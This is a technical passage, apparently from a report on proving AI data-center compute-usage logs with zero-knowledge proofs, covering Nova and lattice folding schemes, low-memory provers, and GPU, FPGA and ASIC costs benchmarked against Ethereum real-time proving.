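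In ordinary recursion, the operator makes a full proof at every step, and each proof also shows that the previous one was checked. Folding avoids most of this work by merging two unproved statements into one of the same size, so the operator needs a full proof only for the final merged statement. The best-known folding scheme is Nova, which Kothapalli and colleagues introduced in 2022.

Nova writes a computation as a set of multiplications in the form

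Az ∘ Bz = Cz

z is a list of all the values in the computation, both private and public, plus the number 1. A, B and C are fixed tables of coefficients (matrices) that select and add up the right values for each equation, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Every batch uses the same three matrices because it goes through the same F.

Merging is hard because the obvious way to combine two true statements can produce a false one. For a computation with one equation, a × b = c, two true statements are 3 × 4 = 12 and 5 × 2 = 10. The obvious method is to pick a random number r, multiply the second statement's values by r, and add the results to the first statement's values. With r = 2, this gives a = 13, b = 8 and c = 32, but 13 × 8 is 104.

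Nova solves this by relaxing the equation to

Az ∘ Bz = uCz + E

where u is a single number and E is a list of error terms, one per equation. The 1 in z also becomes u. A fresh statement has u = 1 and E = 0, which gives the original equation.

To fold two relaxed statements, the prover sets z = z1 + r·z2 and u = u1 + r·u2. Multiplying out the left side gives

Az ∘ Bz = Az1 ∘ Bz1 + r(Az1 ∘ Bz2 + Az2 ∘ Bz1) + r²(Az2 ∘ Bz2)

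Both statements are true, so the prover can replace Az1 ∘ Bz1 with u1Cz1 + E1, and Az2 ∘ Bz2 with u2Cz2 + E2. On the right side,

uCz = u1Cz1 + r(u1Cz2 + u2Cz1) + r²u2Cz2

Subtracting this from the left side leaves the new error:

E = E1 + rT + r²E2

where T = Az1 ∘ Bz2 + Az2 ∘ Bz1 − u1Cz2 − u2Cz1

T is called the cross term. In the example, T = 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 − 10 − 12 = 4, so E = 2 × 4 = 8. With u = 1 + 2 = 3, the folded statement is 13 × 8 = 3 × 32 + 8, and both sides equal 104.

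The verifier can't see z or E, so it works with commitments to them. Nova needs a commitment scheme in which the commitment to one list plus r times the commitment to another equals the commitment to the first list plus r times the second. Elliptic-curve commitments have this property. The prover sends a commitment to T, the verifier chooses r, and both compute the folded commitments. In the non-interactive version, the prover gets r by hashing the two statements and the commitment to T.

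The prover must commit to T before learning r, because otherwise it could choose a T that makes a false statement pass. Suppose the second statement is the false one 5 × 2 = 11. The correct cross term is now 3, and with r = 2 the folded equation would be 104 = 3 × 34 + 6, which fails because the right side is 108. A prover who knew r in advance could send T = 1 instead, which would make the right side 102 + 2 = 104, and the false statement would pass. But if the prover had committed to T = 1 and r then turned out to be 3, the two sides would be 180 and 183, and the check would fail.

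More generally, the gap between the two sides of a folded equation is

D1 + r(T − T′) + r²D2

where D1 and D2 are the amounts by which the original equations fail, T is the correct cross term and T′ is the one the prover sent. If either original statement is false, D1 or D2 is nonzero for at least one equation. A quadratic that isn't zero everywhere has at most two roots, so at most two values of r can hide the error. In a field with about 2^254 elements, the prover has almost no chance of getting one of them.

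The formal proof also shows that a prover that can reliably produce valid folded statements must know the private values behind them, including the records. This follows because anyone with valid folded results for three different values of r could solve for both original sets of values and error terms.

### What each step costs

To turn folding into IVC, Nova adds the folding verifier to the circuit for F. In each step, this larger circuit processes the new records and checks that the prover correctly folded the previous step into a running statement. At the end, the operator uses a short conventional proof to prove both the running statement and the latest step, which hasn't been folded yet.

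The folding verifier mainly multiplies two points on an elliptic curve by numbers, which took about 20,000 equations in the original paper. Kothapalli and colleagues put this at less than a tenth of the overhead of recursion with the best trusted-setup SNARK, and less than a hundredth of that with a SNARK that needs no setup. Microsoft's open-source *Nova* library has since reduced the count to about 10,000 equations. The library uses two curves with compatible number systems, so the verifier appears once on each curve. CycleFold, by Kothapalli and Setty, avoids that duplication.

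With about a million equations per step, Nova took roughly one microsecond per equation on a 16-core server, or about one second per step. Producing the final short proof took 24 times as long as one step, which adds little to a day of proving. That proof was 8 to 9 kilobytes, about 7,400 times smaller than the uncompressed version.

Only the final proof hides the records. The running statement comes with the private values behind it, so the operator must not share it. In Microsoft's library, the prover folds in a random statement before making the final proof to hide the private values.

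The prover uses little memory because it needs only the current step and the running statement. A list of roughly a million 32-byte values takes about 34 megabytes, so a few lists fit in memory on almost any computer.

Folding lowers the overhead of linking steps, but it doesn't reduce the work inside each step, and SHA-256 still makes that work large. In an example on the software directory ecosyste.ms, a Nova step with one SHA-256 compression has 37,034 equations, about 27,000 of them for the compression itself. A million-equation step would therefore hold about 39 compressions, enough for only eight usage records. At one second per step, the reference workload would need more than 200 of the 16-core servers, while BinarySpartan could prove the same hashing on one laptop.

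### Faster folding on elliptic curves

Nova's prover makes two large commitments per step, one to the step's private values and one to the cross term. HyperNova, a later scheme by Kothapalli and Setty, uses the sum-check protocol to avoid the second commitment. It can also fold several statements at once and accepts more types of circuit. In a zkVM built on HyperNova, the work for a step depends on the instruction the program runs, not on all the instructions it could have run.

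*NeutronNova* (Kothapalli and Setty, 2024) shortened the sum-check part. The folding verifier performs three curve multiplications and a fixed number of hashes, however many equations the step contains. In the paper's test, the prover folded a SHA-256 circuit of about a million equations in 91 milliseconds, roughly ten times faster than Nova. If that circuit also holds about 39 compressions, about 20 machines like the one tested could keep up with the reference workload.

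Some of the speed in such systems comes from ordinary engineering. Nearly all the values in a SHA-256 circuit are single bits, and a commitment routine can take advantage of that. *Folding Schemes*, an essay in favor of the method, gives times for committing to about a million values. Nova's own routines took 8.7 milliseconds for single bits and 99 milliseconds for 64-bit values. A common library that wasn't designed for small values took 227 and 283 milliseconds.

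*Interstellar* (Long, 2025) reduces the number of values the prover has to commit to. For matrix multiplication, each fold was 1.59 to 6.74 times faster than with alternative methods, and for chains of an algebraic hash it was up to 2.93 times faster. Long also describes a version in which several provers work on one statement without showing each other their private data. Several data-center operators could use this to prove that their combined computing was below a treaty limit.

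### Folding with lattices

All these schemes depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. It also requires the prover to use numbers of about 256 bits even when the data consists of single bits. Lattice-based commitments avoid both problems, but they make folding harder.

The usual lattice commitment multiplies a list of values s by a public random matrix A and keeps the remainder modulo q. Finding two lists with the same commitment is believed to be hard only if their values are small, and folding makes the values grow. In a simplified version with ordinary integers, suppose every new value is at most 255 and every random multiplier is at most 15. Each fold can then add up to 3,825 to a value in the running list, so after a day of 288 folds the value could exceed a million.

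Fenzi, Knabenhans and colleagues point out in *Lova* that the designer of a long computation would therefore have to know the maximum number of folds before choosing the matrix. A usage log has no last record, so it has no such maximum. A dishonest prover could also start with values that are too large.

In the standard solution, the prover splits large values into small digits and folds the digits instead. In base 256, for example, 4,080 becomes the digits 15 and 240, since 15 × 256 + 240 = 4,080. The prover also proves that the values it started with were small. LatticeFold, by Boneh and Chen, was the first lattice-based scheme to work this way, and LatticeFold+ made that proof faster.

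In tests by the company Nethermind, described in *Introduction to Latticefold*, LatticeFold was much slower than HyperNova, while LatticeFold+ seemed competitive with it. The commitments were about twice as fast as a Merkle tree built with the Keccak hash when the values were small, but two to three times slower when they were large. Osadnik (2026), in *Improving LatticeFold+ with ℓ2-norm Checks*, found that checking that values are small still takes most of the LatticeFold+ prover's time.

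Later schemes reduce this work in different ways. *Neo and SuperNeo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2026) uses commitments that take less computation when the values have fewer bits, which would suit a SHA-256 circuit well. The prover can do its checks in a small field, where arithmetic is fast. Neo works only if the circuit repeats the same operations across many pieces of data, and SuperNeo removes that restriction.

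*Cyclo* (Garreta, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2026) checks only the new values and lets those in the running list grow slowly. Its proofs are about 30 kilobytes, a tenth the size of LatticeFold+'s, and its prover is faster. The growth limits the number of folds, so Garreta and colleagues suggest occasionally using LatticeFold+ to make the values small again. The operator of a usage log could do this once a day. *PikkuFold* (Osadnik, 2026) reduces the data sent per fold to 5.5 kilobytes, not counting the commitments to the new inputs, with a similar proving time.

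Researchers disagree about how much recursion overhead these schemes have. Nguyen and Setty list low overhead among SuperNeo's advantages. *ProtogaLattice* (Balbás, Nitulescu and Plançon, 2026) says that LatticeFold+, Neo, SuperNeo and Cyclo all have very large verifier circuits, because the sum-check protocol requires many hashes. The scheme it proposes needs only four hash calls per step, plus a range proof.

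The disagreement is partly over which schemes to compare. Chen, who helped design LatticeFold, estimates that the verifier circuit of a typical lattice scheme has about 100,000 equations for two statements, while that of a hash-based folding scheme has 1 to 10 million. The lattice figure is ten times Nova's but at most a tenth of the hash-based one. For a log, the difference from Nova hardly matters if the steps are large, because a verifier of 100,000 equations adds only 1% to a step of ten million.

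*Symphony* (Chen, 2025) removes the hashes from the circuit. The prover folds a thousand or more statements at once, instead of two at a time. The messages from this fold would exceed 30 megabytes, so the prover sends short commitments to them and separately proves that the messages follow the folding rules. The verifier computes the random numbers itself, outside any circuit.

A single fold of 1,024 statements could hold all 288 batches in a day, but each statement has to be fairly small. An online summary, also titled *Symphony*, projects about 65,000 equations per statement, or 67 million in all. At 27,000 equations per compression, the whole fold covers only about 500 usage records. The summary projects a proof of less than 200 kilobytes that takes tens of milliseconds to check.

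Symphony also suits a finished log better than a growing one. The prover can start before all the statements are available, but it has to read the data several times to keep memory low. Chen lists a low-memory prover that reads the data only once, without recursion, as an open problem. An operator would therefore have to keep each day's records and prove them together.

### Provers that need little memory

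A prover that used little enough memory could prove a whole day's log without splitting it. *Prover space control*, from a16z crypto, describes two ways for a zkVM to limit memory. Almost all zkVMs use the first, called continuations, which splits a long run into segments.

The zkVM first runs the program normally and saves a commitment to the registers and memory at every cut. Different machines can then prove the segments in parallel. Joining two segment proofs requires checking that the second segment starts in the same state the first one ended in, as in the tree of batches. The programmer doesn't have to divide the log by hand.

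Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* shows how much memory use can vary. The table gives peak memory for a test program as its input grows.

| zkVM | Input of 131,072 | Input of 1,048,576 | Input of 4,194,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero | 9.2 GB | 9.2 GB | 9.2 GB |
| OpenVM | 5.4 GB | 12.2 GB | 12.4 GB |
| SP1 | 9.2 GB | 25.9 GB | 51.3 GB |
| Stwo | 12.2 GB | 24.6 GB | 72.3 GB |
| Jolt | 8.8 GB | 50.9 GB | no result |

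RISC Zero's memory use stayed flat as runs got longer, and OpenVM's leveled off. Either could therefore prove a log of any length on the same machine, although longer logs would still take more time. These measurements predate Lattice Jolt, which uses less memory per cycle, but its total memory use still grows with the length of the run.

The other way is to recompute intermediate values when the prover needs them instead of storing them all. Nair, Thaler and Zhu (2025) showed how to do this for Jolt without recursion, and estimated that proving would take less than twice as long. a16z crypto planned a version that could prove runs of any length in under 2 gigabytes of memory. But *Folding Schemes* argues that this approach needs many other changes to the prover and is still slower than folding.

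*Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025) goes further in theory, reducing memory from proportional to the computation's length to roughly the square root of that length. Hashing a day's log in ordinary zkVM instructions takes about 2.4 trillion cycles, and the square root of that is about 1.5 million. The actual saving depends on constant factors, and a prover that repeatedly recomputes its data can take much longer. Other designs keep the data on disk and read it in order, which is practical because disk space is much cheaper than memory.

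Even a perfect low-memory prover can't finish a proof about a log that is still growing, so the operator would still have to cut the log into segments. But it could cut once a day instead of every five minutes. It could then send the verifier one proof a day and link the days with commitments, without recursion.

### Why most zkVMs use segments instead of folding

Most zkVMs commit to their data with hashes, which rules out the usual kind of folding. A verifier can't fold hash commitments as Nova folds elliptic-curve ones, because adding two Merkle roots doesn't give the root of the combined data. Hash-based folding schemes such as Arc work around this, but Nguyen and Setty note that these schemes have large verifier circuits. Developers who already have a fast hash-based prover can more easily prove large segments and join the proofs.

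Early zkVMs that used folding performed badly, which *Folding Schemes* attributes to their design rather than to folding itself. Some folded after every processor cycle, so proving a single addition added thousands of equations of overhead. Others used Merkle trees to check memory, or folded everything in one long chain instead of a tree. But according to the essay, a conventional sum-check prover with unlimited memory would do about as much work as NeutronNova. Folding uses less memory and reduces the work needed for recursion, but these advantages matter less to a company with many large machines.

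Nova has the most mature code of the folding schemes here. Its library is open source and supports several elliptic curves, and *nova-snark 0.74.0* shows a long series of releases. But Microsoft warns that subtle bugs are a constant concern in code this complex. The lattice schemes are newer and are mostly research prototypes. Zero Knowledge's *Folding Meet Lattices*, a summary of a podcast interview with Chen, says elliptic-curve folding is still faster but lattices are catching up. Lattice Jolt, a working zkVM, uses lattice commitments to commit to data but not to fold statements.

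By contrast, a16z crypto says that nearly all quantum-resistant SNARKs in production use hashes. An operator starting now would probably choose one of these zkVMs and let it handle the segments and joins. The fastest SHA-256 provers come from separate work, and their hashing speeds don't include the time to check one proof inside another. An operator who wanted that speed could still use them with linked commitments and let the regulator check 288 proofs a day.

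## GPUs, special-purpose chips and the Ethereum benchmarks

A purpose-built SHA-256 circuit running on a laptop can keep up with the reference log. An operator that prefers a zkVM needs GPUs. The best public evidence of how many comes from Ethereum, where several teams compete to prove each block before the next appears.

### What limits each operation

A prover spends most of its time on multi-scalar multiplication, sum-check, number-theoretic transforms and hashing. Adding arithmetic units to a chip speeds up these operations only if memory supplies data fast enough to keep the units busy.

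Multi-scalar multiplication (MSM) produces elliptic-curve commitments. To compute 3P + 5Q + 3R, where P, Q and R are points on the curve, the prover first adds P and R because they have the same multiplier, then computes 3(P + R) + 5Q. Real multipliers have about 250 bits, so provers cut them into shorter pieces and group the points separately for each piece. Adding two points takes about ten multiplications of very large numbers, so MSM does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads, and that arithmetic limits its speed. In *Need for zkSpeed*, Daftardar, Bünz and colleagues (2025) counted 1.16 billion multiplications on 127 megabytes of input for one MSM step, or about nine per byte.

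Sum-check does far less arithmetic per byte. In every round, the prover reads a whole column, performs a few operations on each value, and writes back a column half as long. Daftardar and colleagues counted 78 million multiplications on 332 megabytes for one sum-check step, or 0.22 per byte, and 0.04 per byte for another, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory. The prover also can't start the next round early, because it needs a random number that depends on the result of the current one.

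A number-theoretic transform (NTT) is a fast Fourier transform over a finite field. It evaluates a polynomial at many points, a step that STARKs, Groth16 and PLONK all require. For example, at x = 1 and x = −1, the even-power terms of 40 + 25x + 30x² add up to 70, and the odd-power term is 25 or −25. The prover gets both values, 95 and 45, by adding 25 to 70 and subtracting it from 70. By repeating this on smaller and smaller groups of terms, it can evaluate a polynomial with a million coefficients at a million points in 20 stages, using about 10 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

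If the data fits on the chip, an NTT can reuse it in every stage, and arithmetic limits its speed. Otherwise the prover has to move the data on and off the chip repeatedly. In *SZKP* (2024), a design for a proving chip, the NTT unit needed the most memory bandwidth, while the MSM unit worked well with much less.

Hash-based provers also hash the values they commit to. One run of Poseidon2 takes nearly 300 multiplications for 64 bytes, not counting the mixing steps, so arithmetic probably limits these provers too. However, each of these 31-bit multiplications takes far less work than one in an MSM.

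| Operation | Used by | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| MSM | Groth16, PLONK, elliptic-curve folding | arithmetic |
| Sum-check | Spartan, Binius | memory bandwidth |
| NTT | Groth16, PLONK, STARKs | arithmetic if the data fits on the chip, otherwise memory bandwidth |
| Hashing | STARKs and other hash-based provers | arithmetic |

Cryptographers often prefer sum-check to NTTs because its work grows only in proportion to the size of the table, while chip designers have tended to prefer NTTs because NTTs reuse data. *When Proofs Meet Hardware* (Mo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulation, giving both the same on-chip memory and bandwidth. On tables of about a million rows, NTTs were faster for simple rules over four or more columns, because the chip could finish one column before loading the next, whereas sum-check needs all the columns at once. Sum-check was faster when a rule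 multiplied many columns together, and it was always faster on tables of four billion rows, where not even one column fits on the chip.

A five-minute batch of the reference log takes up about 7 gigabytes even at one bit per AND, far more than any chip can hold. That size favors sum-check, although Mo and colleagues tested 255-bit numbers, not single bits.

GPUs suit all four operations because they can process thousands of values in parallel. In *ZKProphet*, Verma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that GPUs ran Groth16 provers up to about 200 times faster than a server's CPUs. One large multiplication takes more than six times as many clock cycles on the GPU as on a CPU, but the A40 they tested can run 10,752 threads at once, compared with about 256 on a typical CPU.

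Developers have concentrated on MSM, which is now up to 800 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU, while NTTs are at most 50 times faster. As a result, NTTs take up to 91% of the time needed to generate large Groth16 proofs. Much of that time is spent moving data between main memory and the GPU, so better software could still make proof generation considerably faster.

An AI company's own chips offer no particular advantage for generating proofs. Proofs run on a GPU's ordinary integer units, and Verma and colleagues found that they did not use the tensor circuits that make AI chips fast. NVIDIA's L40S, which has about 25% more of the processor blocks that contain the integer units than the H100, was 1.5 times faster at large multiplications. An operator with 100,000 H100s could spare a few for proving, but ordinary graphics cards would probably work just as well.

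### From 200 GPUs to one

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and computers called validators rerun all the transactions to check it. The Ethereum Foundation wants validators to be able to check a proof instead. In 2025 its public tracker, Ethproofs, verified proofs for about 200,000 blocks from seven zkVMs, according to *Ethproofs 2025 Review & 2026 Roadmap for Real-Time Proving* (Ethproofs, 2025).

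Proving Ethereum blocks resembles proving compute logs in that new data keeps arriving on a schedule. But a block proof has to finish within seconds, while a regulator could probably wait hours for a proof about a log. Ethereum blocks are also public, so these benchmarks don't measure the extra work of hiding the inputs.

*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) gives the Ethereum Foundation's definition of real-time proving. A prover must prove at least 99% of blocks in 10 seconds or less, on hardware that costs no more than $100,000 and draws no more than 10 kilowatts. Ten seconds is roughly what remains of Ethereum's 12-second slot after data has crossed the network. The Foundation wants people to be able to prove blocks at home, so it limited power to what most houses can supply and set a maximum hardware price not far above the deposit then required of a validator, about $80,000. The definition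 also covers proof size, security and open-source code.

The company Succinct came close to this speed in May 2025, but with far too much hardware. It ran its zkVM, SP1 Hypercube, on 10,000 blocks with 200 RTX 4090 graphics cards. According to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, 93% of the proofs finished within 12 seconds.

By November, Succinct needed only 16 RTX 5090s. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that 99.7% of 954 randomly chosen blocks took less than 12 seconds to prove and 95.4% took less than 10, so this version still missed the Foundation's speed target.

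OpenVM 2.0 Beta met that target in April 2026 with ten RTX 5090s. Sun tested it on 7,200 blocks, a day's worth, starting from block 24,000,000. With ten cards, 99% of proofs finished within 10.0 seconds, and with eight, within 12.5 seconds. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) then reported 9.7 seconds with four cards, using OpenVM 2.1 Preview on a set of the same size from the same starting block. Axiom advises against using the preview in production.

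On October 13, 2026, the ZKsync project announced that its Airbender Prime could prove Ethereum blocks on a single GPU, an RTX PRO 6000. EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* reports that, of 7,200 consecutive blocks, 99% took less than 10 seconds each and all took less than 12. Unchained's *ZKsync's Airbender Helps Prove Ethereum Blocks in Under 35 Seconds* reported that an earlier version of Airbender needed up to 35 seconds per block on one GPU.

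| Date | Prover | GPUs | Blocks | Average | 99th percentile | GPU-seconds per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 200 RTX 4090s | 10,000 | 10.3 s | over 12 s | 2,060 |
| Nov 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 16 RTX 5090s | 954 | not given | 10 to 12 s | not given |
| Apr 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 10 RTX 5090s | 7,200 | 5.5 s | 10.0 s | 55 |
| Jul 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090s | 7,200 | 5.0 s | 9.7 s | 20 |
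| Oct 2026 | Airbender Prime | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 7,200 | not given | under 10 s | about 10 at most |

The last column multiplies the number of GPUs by the average time. For a log, this product is a better guide than the time alone, because an operator can wait for any single proof but needs enough total capacity. The product fell about a hundredfold between May 2025 and July 2026.

Better hardware explains only a small part of Succinct's drop from 200 cards to 16, a factor of 12.5. The RTX 5090 has 170 processor blocks, compared with 128 in the 4090, and NVIDIA doubled the integer throughput of each block, so a 5090 does at most about 2.7 times as much integer work per clock cycle. Software must therefore account for a factor of at least four or five. Succinct credits changes to its circuits, its GPU code, how fast it runs programs before proving them, and how it coordinates the cluster.

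The OpenVM results isolate the effect of software more cleanly, because the cards and the starting block stayed the same. On 16 RTX 5090s, the average time fell from 4.7 seconds in the April beta to 3.9 in the production release in early July and 2.4 in the preview three weeks later. The 99th percentile fell from 7.9 seconds to 6.3 and then 3.7.

Sun attributes most of the last improvement to work on the CPU. Before proving a program, the preview translates it into C and compiles that for the host machine, which makes the program run faster. This might help a log prover less. An operator with a queue of batches can run the next batch on the CPU while the GPUs prove the current one, so slow execution doesn't necessarily delay proving.

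Proving the reference log takes fewer cycles than proving Ethereum. The Block reports over 600 million cycles per block for the May 2025 system, or more than 3 billion a minute. Hashing a minute of the log in ordinary instructions takes about 1.7 billion cycles. Hardware that proves Ethereum in real time could probably keep up with the log, even without a SHA-256 precompile. This is a rough comparison, because Ethereum provers use precompiles for much of their cryptography and some cycles take far longer to prove than others.

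### The Sepolia trial

A trial on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, gives more direct evidence about continuous operation, because the proofs have to keep pace with new blocks. Tau Lepton, a research engineer at the Ethereum Foundation, ran it with OpenVM on 16 RTX 5090s. Eight cards proved blocks using ethrex and the other eight using reth. Both are execution clients, the programs validators use to run transactions.

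By late October 2026, the trial had produced more than 36,000 proofs, each in six to seven seconds, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*. With a block every 12 seconds, 36,000 proofs cover two and a half days of blocks if both clients proved every block, or five days if they split the blocks between them.

Nobody on the network depends on these proofs yet. Lepton told validators to keep running their execution clients and not to use the proofs when choosing between competing versions of the chain. If a proof is late or wrong, the execution clients still catch it. A regulator that accepted proofs about a private log would have no such backup, because it couldn't rerun the check without seeing the records.

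Ethproofs also sets a modest standard for uptime. To join its group of most reliable provers, a team must have a 99th percentile proving time below 8 seconds and be online at least 90% of the time. A log prover that was offline for a tenth of the time would need about 11% more capacity to catch up. That capacity is easy to add but would have to be in place beforehand, and a regulator would need to decide how late a proof could be.

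### Why some blocks take much longer

Ethereum limits each block's gas, a unit that reflects how much work a transaction takes on an ordinary computer. Gas is a poor guide to proving time. *The Hunt*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, identified 228 real blocks that took unusually long to prove and compared each with a block that used about the same gas and had the same prover. The slow blocks typically took two to four times as long to prove.

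The slow blocks used more of their gas on large-number arithmetic and elliptic-curve operations. For example, they used about 5.6 times as much gas on one operation that checks a polynomial commitment. An ordinary processor does such arithmetic quickly, but expressing it in a circuit takes a lot of work.

Oshitani, in *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, measured the operations one at a time on four RTX 4090s. For each operation, Oshitani built several blocks that differed only in how often they used it, then measured how much proving time each extra use added. Proving time rose almost in proportion to cycles for any single operation, but the time per cycle varied widely between operations. In SP1, an elliptic-curve addition took about 930 nanoseconds per cycle, while removing a value from the stack took about 63.

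In Oshitani's tests, RISC Zero proved SHA-256 about ten times faster than SP1 for the same gas but was about 12 times slower on Keccak, probably because the two zkVMs have different precompiles. Ethereum mainly uses Keccak, so a zkVM that does well on Ethereum blocks may do badly on a log hashed with SHA-256.

Proving time should vary much less for log records than for Ethereum blocks, because every record has the same length, needs the same five compressions and goes through the same rule. A batch could still be larger than usual if many delayed records arrived at once, or need extra steps if many counters reset. But nobody outside the data center can add records that are hard to prove, whereas anyone can send Ethereum a transaction designed to slow the provers down.

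A real-time Ethereum prover needs extra capacity for slow blocks, and it rarely uses that capacity. With OpenVM 2.0 Beta on 16 cards, the slowest block took 2.2 times as long as the average. The four cards running OpenVM 2.1 Preview were busy for an average of 5 seconds out of every 12, leaving them idle 58% of the time. A log prover could spend nearly all of that idle time on the next batch, so its operator can run the hardware closer to full capacity.

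### What is lost by adding GPUs

Several GPUs never quite multiply the speed of one. OpenVM 2.0 Beta proved 19.4 million cycles a second on one RTX 5090 and 964 million on 64. With perfect scaling, 64 cards would reach

64 × 19.4 million = 1,242 million cycles a second

so the cluster achieved 964 / 1,242, or about 78%. It did the work of roughly 50 cards.

A small amount of work that can't be shared would explain this. If a fraction s of the work has to run on one machine while the others wait, the speedup from 64 GPUs is 1 / (s + (1 − s) / 64). Setting this to 49.7 gives s = 0.0046, so less than half a percent of the work would be enough to lose the equivalent of 14 GPUs. In practice, some of the loss probably comes from sending data between machines and joining the proofs of separate segments.

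Short jobs scale worse because there is less work to split among the cards. Going from 8 to 16 cards reduced OpenVM 2.0 Beta's average proving time for an Ethereum block from 6.5 seconds to 4.7, about 69% of the ideal speedup. With the July preview, quadrupling the cards from 4 to 16 roughly halved the average, from 5.0 seconds to 2.4.

An operator can avoid most of this loss by giving each GPU its own batch and joining the finished proofs in a tree, as long as each batch fits in one GPU's memory.

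### Price and energy

Sun gives an average cost of one cent per block for OpenVM 2.0 Beta, at 4.4 seconds on 16 GPUs. This implies a price for GPU time:

- 16 GPUs × 4.4 seconds = 70.4 GPU-seconds.
- $0.01 / 70.4 × 3,600 = $0.51 per GPU-hour.

The one-cent figure may be rounded from anything between 0.5 and 1.5 cents, which would give a range of about $0.26 to $0.77.

*The Ethproofs 5090 Price Index* (Ethproofs, 2025) puts the typical price of renting an RTX 5090 at $0.37 to $0.47 per hour. It uses the median price on the rental marketplace Vast.ai, counting only hosts that are online at least 99.9% of the time. At those prices, proving a block would cost 0.7 to 0.9 cents, which is consistent with Sun's figure.

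Both calculations count only the time spent proving. A team that rents 16 cards continuously pays for all 12 seconds of each slot. At $0.51 per card per hour, that comes to 2.7 cents per block. A log prover that is busy nearly all the time would come much closer to the quoted cost.

GPU prices can also change quickly. Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, reports a 38% jump in GPU rental costs amid a boom in cryptocurrency mining. A similar rise would bring the Ethproofs range to $0.51–$0.65 an hour.

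Older cost claims deserve some caution. Ethproofs says that the cost of a proof fell from $1.69 to under a cent during 2025, a factor of more than 169, but also that costs fell by a factor of 15. It has since abandoned the method behind its 2025 figures, which relied on outdated cloud prices and on guesses about which cloud machine matched each team's hardware.

Ethproofs plans to rank provers by energy use because it is easier to compare across countries and years. Its formula multiplies the number of GPUs, the rated power of each, and the proving time. The table applies this formula to the average times above, using 450 watts for an RTX 4090 and 575 watts for a 5090.

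| Prover | GPUs | Power while proving | Energy per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP1 Hypercube, May 2025 | 200 | 90 kW | 258 Wh |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 16 | 9.2 kW | 12 Wh |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 10 | 5.8 kW | 8.8 Wh |
| OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 16 | 9.2 kW | 6.1 Wh |
| OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 | 2.3 kW | 3.2 Wh |

The formula leaves out the host computers, cooling and idle time. Sixteen cards leave only 0.8 kilowatts of the Foundation's 10-kilowatt limit for everything else, while four leave 7.7. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 3.2 watt-hours that four cards use in five seconds cost about 0.03 cents, a small part of the roughly 0.2 cents it costs to rent them for that time.

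GPUs use much less energy than CPUs, but how much less depends on the operation. Verma and colleagues found that a CPU used about three times as much energy as a GPU for NTTs and up to 400 times as much for the largest MSMs.

The Ethereum Foundation's limits, including ten kilowatts of power, were meant for provers run at home. That much power is negligible for a data center with 100,000 AI chips, which draws tens of megawatts or more. Meeting the limits matters to an operator mainly because it shows that the prover would fit in one rack, where a regulator's inspectors could also examine it.

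### FPGAs and custom chips

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) could replace GPUs. Engineers can reconfigure an FPGA after buying it, while an ASIC does one job fixed before manufacture. Lavin and colleagues rate FPGAs as strong for NTTs when the data can stream through them, and ASICs as strong when designed specifically for the task.

FPGA results so far give little evidence of how the chips would perform on whole proofs. Mo and colleagues cite designs by the trading firm Jane Street for MSM and NTTs, and one by Irreducible for NTTs. A full prover also has to run the program, hash its data and move results between steps. On Ethproofs, where teams prove complete blocks, over 90% of clusters had RTX 5090 GPUs or were moving to them by December 2025.

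The ASICs with the highest published speeds exist only as designs. Daftardar and colleagues modeled zkSpeed, a 366-square-millimeter chip with 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and estimated that it would be 801 times faster than a CPU. Its successor, described in *zkPHIRE* (2025), would be 1,486 times faster than a CPU and about 12 times faster than earlier ASIC designs.

Mo and colleagues, whose team overlaps with zkSpeed's, generated detailed circuits and used commercial tools to estimate the circuits' area and power in an older manufacturing process. They then scaled the results to a newer process with standard factors and simulated the chip's speed. These estimates capture the arithmetic and memory traffic well, but they are not measurements, and a manufactured chip could run slower or hotter.

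The comparison with CPUs also overstates the practical gain, because an operator would otherwise buy GPUs. Verma and colleagues found GPUs up to about 200 times faster than CPUs. They tested a different proof system, so dividing zkSpeed's speedup over CPUs by theirs gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that zkSpeed might be several times faster than a good GPU, not hundreds of times.

Cysic, which develops proving hardware, makes a much larger claim. BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification Economical* (2026) reports that one of the company's ZK Pro units could replace roughly 50 GPUs and use a fraction of the power. This is an internal estimate, not a measurement. Such ratios also become outdated quickly. For example, OpenVM's developers made the same 16 GPUs almost twice as fast between April and July 2026.

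The main risk of an ASIC is that cryptographers will change the algorithm after the chip is finished. zkSpeed's circuits handle 255-bit and 381-bit numbers for one elliptic-curve proof system. OpenVM is a hash-based system, Lattice Jolt uses 128-bit numbers, and the fastest SHA-256 provers work over bits, so none of them would gain much from a chip like zkSpeed's. zkSpeed's sum-check unit also handles only three equations. zkPHIRE, which came out four months later, has a programmable unit that accepts many more, but it is still designed for provers based on sum-check.

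GPU owners, by contrast, got all of OpenVM's improvements by installing new software. Engineers can reconfigure an FPGA for a new proof system, but they have to design the new circuit first.

An ASIC would save very little money on a single site's log. Two RTX 5090s rent for about a dollar an hour, and if they can keep up with the reference workload, a chip that replaces 50 GPUs would spend most of its time idle. Custom hardware makes more sense for a company that sells proofs to many customers, or for an operator whose rules require a signature check on every record.

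## Checking that proofs cannot be forged and do not leak

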